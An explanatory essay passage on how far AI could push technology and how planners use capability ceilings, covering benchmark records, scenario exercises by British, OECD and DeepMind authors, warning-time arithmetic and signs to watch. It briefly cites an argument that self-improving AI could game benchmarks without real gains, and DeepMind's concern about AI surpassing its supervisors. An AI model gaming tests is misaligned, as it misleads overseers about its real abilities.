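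Even where people have tried hard for a long time, they have looked at only some of the possible designs, and so has evolution. A protein made of 100 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, could have 20¹⁰⁰ different sequences, or about 10¹³⁰. If 10³⁰ microbes had each tried a new one a thousand times a year for four billion years, they would have tried 4 × 10⁴² of them, a negligible share. Engineers mostly design products that they understand and can sell, which further limits the designs they try.

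Comparing what evolution and human engineering have found is more informative than counting untried designs, because each has found things that the other missed by a wide margin. Nerves carry signals at up to about 120 metres per second, while light in a glass fibre travels more than a million times faster. Yet no engineer has made a hand that heals. Since neither search came close to finding everything the other did, there are probably good designs that both have missed, but this doesn't help us find them or estimate how long that would take.

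### The record of AI benchmarks

Predictions about what AI can't do have held up poorly on benchmarks, the standard sets of problems for comparing AI systems. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best system solved about 5% of them in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set fourteen months later. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best score rose from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September.

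The 2025 scores were a very poor guide to 2026. But we can infer very little from these results about starships or nanofactories. A failed attempt at a mathematics problem uses almost no resources, and a system can make thousands of attempts in parallel, whereas each attempt at a new alloy uses up material and furnace time. Benchmark designers also choose problems that they know have solutions, but nobody knows whether any chemistry would work for a diamond nanofactory of the kind Drexler described.

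The scores may exaggerate progress at mental work too. The same model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, but 99.9% with software features that OpenAI had designed to manage its memory. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that an isolated AI that used benchmarks to improve itself would only seem to approach superintelligence, because its gains would not carry over outside the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that passing the bar exam shows that a system can recall and apply legal knowledge, but that an exam can't easily measure whether it would prepare a good court filing.

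The benchmark record is mainly evidence against confident predictions that AI will stay at its present level in work that a computer can do and check. The forecasting and persuasion tests described earlier support the same conclusion, since AI caught up with very skilled people in both.

### Asking what sets the limit

Published estimates of how far a technology could improve often address a narrower question than how far advanced AI could improve it. Cullen (2009), in *Engineering fundamentals of Energy Efficiency*, complained that earlier studies of energy saving had considered only known technologies under current economic conditions. That approach is sensible for choosing next year's investments, but its results depend on today's prices and designs.

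A better approach is to take one measurable quantity at a time and ask what stops it from improving, and whether more research, more labour or a different choice would remove the obstacle. The table does this for six present-day limits.

| Present limit | What mainly sets it | Room to improve | Is the present a good guide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors are about 90% efficient | Conservation of energy | 1.1 times | Yes |
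| Smelting aluminium takes 54 MJ of electricity per kilogram | Energy needed to split the ore | Nearly 2 times | Yes, for energy use |
| Chip efficiency | The CMOS design, and later the cost of erasing bits | About 200 times with CMOS | For the next few years only |
| Solar panels last 25 years | Buyers' preference for durable panels | Panels could be far lighter if they lasted one year | No |
| Factories take one to two years to build | Working hours, permits and deliveries | Perhaps down to weeks for simple plants | Mostly no |
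| Drug trials take years | Biology, number of volunteers and regulation | Varies with the disease | Yes, where effects appear slowly |

An aluminium smelter can't save much more energy, but its owner might build it in a tenth of the time or with much less steel. So when one measure of a technology stops improving, that doesn't show the whole technology is mature.

Factories take so long to build partly because people do the work. A site that operates 40 hours a week is idle for more than three quarters of the time, so a crew of the same size working around the clock could in principle finish in about a quarter of the time. In early 2020, builders in Wuhan put up a hospital with about 1,000 beds in roughly ten days, using prefabricated rooms and thousands of workers in shifts. A chip plant is much harder to build, and removing one obstacle exposes another. Even if robots work all night, the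 site may have to wait for a transformer, for a permit, or for concrete to harden.

Drug trials combine limits that money can shift with others that it can't. To find out whether a drug prevents a disease, researchers usually have to wait until enough people in the trial have caught it:

waiting time = cases needed ÷ (people in the trial × share who fall ill each year)

Suppose a trial needs 170 cases of a disease that affects 1% of people a year. If we ignore the cases that the drug prevents, the trial takes 20 months with 10,000 people and two months with 100,000. Pfizer's main Covid vaccine trial produced results in under four months because it had more than 40,000 volunteers and the disease was spreading fast. But a trial can't show within two months whether a drug causes cancer after five years, however many volunteers it has. AI might find an early sign in the blood that reliably predicts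 the cancer, but researchers would have to follow some patients for years to confirm this.

People can also be wrong about what sets a limit. In 1873 the physicist Ernst Abbe showed that a light microscope can't separate two points closer together than about half the wavelength of light, or 200 nanometres. Biologists treated this as final for more than a century. Then several physicists and chemists found ways to make only a few molecules glow at a time, locate each one precisely and combine the results into a picture about ten times sharper. Abbe's physics was correct, but it applied to imaging all the points at once.

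## How do planners use these estimates?

Governments and AI companies have to make some decisions long before they know how far AI will advance, because building a power line or developing a method for keeping a new kind of AI system safe takes years. Many use scenario planning, in which they write several internally consistent accounts of the future and check how a decision would turn out in each. They look for decisions that work tolerably in all of them, even if another choice would be better in the most likely one.

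The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous in the early 1970s when, shortly before the 1973 oil crisis, its planners considered a future in which oil producers restricted supply. *The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), offers five scenarios, from a new AI winter (a slump in progress and investment) to an intelligence explosion. CFG adapted ideas from Shell's recent energy scenarios, climate researchers' pathways and a RAND study of future military technology.

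### Building a set of scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which advises the British government, published its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* in April 2025. In 2023, the office started with five important but uncertain factors and gave each two extreme outcomes, making 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It removed the inconsistent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five most informative.

The Government Office for Science published a new set of scenarios in June 2026 because AI had changed so much since the previous set. *AI Scenarios 2030* scores six factors from 1 to 5: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. All five scenarios leave out any new action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and see what it changes.

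| Scenario | Capability score | AI in 2030 | British economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | Does many digital tasks but struggles with open-ended ones | Hardly any gain |
| Open Frontier | 1 | Equally able, but many countries make leading systems | Modest gain |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | Can do most remote work, with people still involved | Growth returns to the rates of the early 2000s |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | Equally able, but replaces many workers | Unemployment cancels most of the gain |
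| Take-Off | 5 | Beats experts at nearly all mental tasks | Growth like that of the post-war boom |

Ceilings matter most at the outer edge of such a range because no scenario can go beyond them, but the outermost scenario may stop well short of them. The Government Office for Science warns that a score of 5 represents an extreme outcome that is plausible by 2030, not an absolute maximum. Even in Take-Off, the economy grows by a few per cent a year and large-scale automation of physical work probably arrives only by 2040, whereas output in Binder's fully automated economy doubles every 9 to 14 months. Testing a 30-year infrastructure plan against Take-Off therefore does not test it against automated industry.

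Planners disagree about whether to give scenarios probabilities. The Government Office for Science gives none, and argues that more data or calculation can't remove uncertainty this deep. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises planners to stop debating precise probabilities and prepare for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging. But choosing five combinations out of 32 is already a judgement about likelihood, and so is deciding how much to spend on each. A rough judgement is often enough, because preparation is worth its cost whenever the scenario is more likely than

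break-even probability = cost of preparing ÷ loss that preparing would prevent

If £10 million of backup equipment would prevent a £2 billion loss, the planner need only decide whether the chance is above 0.5%.

### What the main exercises assume about limits

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from AI. They plan for systems at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and think these could plausibly arrive by 2030. They set physical limits aside as too distant to affect that date. Moore's law, which they take to be a doubling every 18 months, would reach the limit of Lloyd's one-kilogram computer by 2250 and the limit set by the expansion of the universe in about 600 years.

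These are about the loosest limits anyone could choose. At the recent rate of improvement, CMOS chips would reach their ceiling in only about two decades. That is well after 2030, so the conclusion holds, but someone planning for 2050 could not rely on it.

Infrastructure could stop progress much sooner. Shah and colleagues rely on a study that found that probably none of four constraints (electricity, chips, data and the time needed for each training step) would prevent a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. The largest outside estimates for runs so far are about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ from there in four years, the computing used would have to grow by a factor of 4.5 each year, which is close to the past rate.

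Shah and colleagues assume that AI progress will not stop at the human level, and this assumption affects their plan more than any other. They looked for a principled reason why AI should stop improving once it matched the best people and found none. They also point to chess, where the best program is rated 3643 and the highest rating a person has reached is 2882. By the standard formula, the program would score about 99% against that player. Chess is a favourable example, but the plan fails if AI surpasses its supervisors in even a few dangerous fields. They therefore want AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems.

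Planners prepare for the next few steps in AI capability and leave superintelligence for later, rather than trying to prepare for everything up to the physical ceiling. They assume that abilities won't jump suddenly as long as computing and research effort grow gradually. This assumption is about how much abilities change with each step, not how long a step takes. Suppose that each step is a tenfold increase in effective compute. Forethought's central estimate for software then allows 12 steps, and the company could test its methods after each one. It would have 12 years to do this if each step took a year, but only one year if each took a month. Because the steps could come this quickly, Shah and colleagues also want AI to speed up safety research.

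Forethought uses ceilings more directly. Its totals of 12, 18 and 23 orders of magnitude (32 with the Sun's whole output) are the limits of three kinds of intelligence explosion, which would be visible to outsiders to different degrees:

- A software explosion could happen inside existing data centres, where outsiders might notice very little.
- If the explosion also needed better chip technology, chip makers would have to produce the new designs, so their suppliers and customers would probably notice.
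- A full-stack explosion, which also needs many more chips, would require mines, factories and power plants that anyone could see from a satellite.

AI 2027, the scenario that AI Futures published in April 2025, tells one month-by-month story with two endings. Software gains drive most of the AI progress in it, so limits on chips and factories hardly slow AI down at first. In December 2025 the group released a revised model that puts a limit on research skill, and its forecasters have kept changing their estimates since. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) assumed that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Planners who use only the original scenario are relying on assumptions that the group has since changed.

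The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes four possible futures in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). AI progress could stall, slow, continue or accelerate. If it stalls, AI in 2030 does tasks that take people hours. If it continues, AI does many tasks that take people a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at mental work, and one variant includes superintelligence. The paper gives no probabilities and says the evidence is too weak to rule out any of the four.

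None of the British scenarios includes a complete stall, since even their lowest capability score means AI substantially better than in 2026. A hospital plan that depended on better models could therefore work in all five scenarios and still fail if progress stopped. The OECD has a stall scenario, but it is becoming outdated because it describes a plateau at roughly the level of October 2025, which AI has already passed.

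Neither exercise calculates physical ceilings. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that computing, data and energy could hold AI back in many of its scenarios, and calls for more modelling. Its figures for chip clusters also need checking. It reports that the performance of leading clusters doubles every 10 months and that clusters could be up to 20 times more powerful by 2028. At that rate, they would be only about 8 times more powerful by the end of 2028 than in June 2026.

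The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drew on the OECD scenarios, according to a summary on the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* page. Its range of outcomes therefore also runs from a plateau to AI that broadly surpasses people. Hobbs and colleagues, in turn, thank Bengio and the report's writing team for their input on the OECD scenarios. Hamish Hobbs and Shane Legg, a co-author of Google DeepMind's paper, are both listed among the outside experts who helped with the British scenarios. The fastest OECD and British scenarios describe robots in nearly the same words. Agreement among these four documents about the range of possible futures is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies would be.

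### How much warning would a plan have?

Forethought estimates that the economy could capture 3,000 times as much energy on Earth, but the estimate doesn't include a date. To get one, a planner has to assume a growth rate. The expansion takes about 11.6 doublings, since 2 to the power of 11.6 is about 3,000. At one doubling a year, it would take about 12 years. At one every 16 days, the shortest doubling time Binder finds for a solar grid and its factories, it would take about six months.

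Suppose a government wants rules in place before a new, automated energy industry captures 100 times as much energy as the world uses now, enough for waste heat to become a serious problem. The warning time is

doubling time × log₂(level that must not be passed ÷ level when someone notices)

The world uses about 20 terawatts, so the level to avoid is 2,000 terawatts.

| Size of the new industry when the government notices | Doublings left | At one doubling a year | At one every 16 days |
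|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | 20.9 | 21 years | 11 months |
| 20 terawatts | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 3.5 months |

If the government needs two years to agree on rules and enforce them, then under slow growth it could start four and a half years after the industry matched present world energy use and still act in time. With 16-day doublings, it would have to start 13 months before the industry reached its first gigawatt. Annual energy statistics would be useless because the whole 3,000-fold expansion could take place between two editions.

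Rivals would also have less time to respond. If energy doubled every year, a country that started a year after the leader would have half as much, but if it doubled every 16 days, a 16-day delay would leave the country just as far behind. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether a country with an economy twice the size of its rival's could gain the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance.

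People and institutions would not speed up to match the technology. In Forethought's paper on preparing for an intelligence explosion, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been far riskier. They also imagine technology advancing at its historical pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. AI advisers could help, but they still expect human brains and official timetables to slow good decisions down, so they want governments to design in advance the institutions that would take longest to set up.

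Planners can use the 16-day figure to test whether a plan would fail, but it is an outer bound, not a forecast. It leaves out the rest of the economy and relies on unproven parts, and land for the panels would run out a tenth of the way to a 3,000-fold increase. At Binder's seven-month doubling time for a whole economy using known methods, that increase would take seven years. One doubling a year is not a forecast either, because it also assumes that machines already do all the work.

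Planners also have to turn these numbers into actions officials can take. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) criticizes the British scenarios for exploring possible worlds without focusing on the abilities a government would need in them. American emergency planners, by contrast, once derived a list of required capabilities from 15 national scenarios. In the energy example, the requirement might be the authority to halt construction within three months of a warning. Parliament could grant that authority in advance, triggered at a stated number of gigawatts, and would lose little if growth turned out to be slow.

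### Mistakes in reading the range

Some planners mistake a ceiling for a prediction. A grid company deciding what to build by 2030 needs a figure like the IEA's central forecast for data centres, which is 950 terawatt-hours a year, or an average of 108 gigawatts. The updated ceiling for AI using energy on Earth was 12,000 terawatts, about 100,000 times higher, so building for it would be absurd. The ceiling is relevant to questions the forecast doesn't help answer, such as who should own the deserts if machines could cover them with solar panels.

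Some planners leave out extreme cases because they seem strange. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1962, in a foreword to a book on Pearl Harbor, that planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* criticises a way of planning that by definition excludes hard-to-anticipate scenarios, the kind the paper expects AI to bring. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that preparations for a hard scenario often work in easier ones too. This is true of backup power or a trained emergency team, but less true of expensive measures such as a long ban on new data centres, which would waste a great deal if AI progress stalled.

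Planners can also leave out the less dramatic scenarios. When Britain's health department adapted the government scenarios, it assumed high AI capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that the important question was how the health service would use advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. But in Slow Burn, one of the omitted scenarios, public opposition keeps AI out of some sensitive uses, including healthcare, and a costly programme could fail for that reason.

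Stacking favourable assumptions is harder to notice, because each one may look reasonable. For its scenarios with high adoption and job losses, the Government Office for Science lists conditions that have to hold together:

- Investment keeps the world's stock of AI chips growing exponentially.
- Training keeps getting more efficient.
- AI becomes much cheaper than employing a person.
- Regulation and public anger don't stop it.
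- Firms have strong reasons to adopt it.
- Britain keeps its access to the best models.
- Organisations and workers change their habits.

If each of the seven conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance of all seven holding would be only 21%. The real chance could be higher because the conditions are linked. Cheap AI, for instance, gives firms a reason to adopt it. The same arithmetic applies to a sceptic who assumes that chips will stay scarce, data will run out, robots will stay clumsy and regulators will stay strict.

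### Signs to watch

The Government Office for Science tells officials to ask what they would need to measure to know which future they are heading for. The table lists some possible answers. Its task lengths come from Hobbs and colleagues' scenarios, and the other thresholds are illustrative.

| Sign | Recent reading | Points to slower progress | Points to faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task AI can complete | 12 hours in February 2026, with success half the time | Stays at hours or days | Reaches a month or more |
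| Gain in training efficiency | About 3 times a year | Below 2 times | Above 10 times |
| AI's part in AI research | Writes most code at one leading company | People still choose and check the experiments | Research continues at full speed without people |
| New materials designed by AI | Laboratories have to make and measure them | No change | Most work at the first attempt |
| Number of robots in the world | Last doubled in six years | Doubling takes five years or more | Doubles in under a year |
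| Time to build an ordinary factory | One to two years | No change | A few months |

No single sign is decisive. If a planner is comparing a fast scenario with a slow one, the rule for combining evidence is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if fast ÷ chance of the sign if slow)

Suppose a planner thinks the fast scenario and the slower one are equally likely, and that the number of robots is four times as likely to double within a year in the fast scenario. If the number does double, the planner should raise the fast scenario's probability from 50% to 80%. A rise in data centres' electricity use should change that probability much less, because companies might be building ahead of demand in either scenario.

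Some of these signs are already hard to measure. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its measurements of task length are unreliable above 16 hours with its current tasks. METR would need longer tasks to distinguish a system that can work for a week from one that can work for a month. Secrecy could further delay planners in recognizing the signs. In the Take-Off scenario, the public can use only systems about six months behind the best, and the whole energy expansion would take six months at Binder's fastest rate.

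The software signs could also change years before the physical ones. Hobbs and colleagues use the name Digital-Only AI for the variant in which AI does its own research but robots and factories improve no faster than before. A government would then need defences against cyberattacks and help for displaced office workers straight away, but rules on land and waste heat could wait until the first automated factories began to build more factories.
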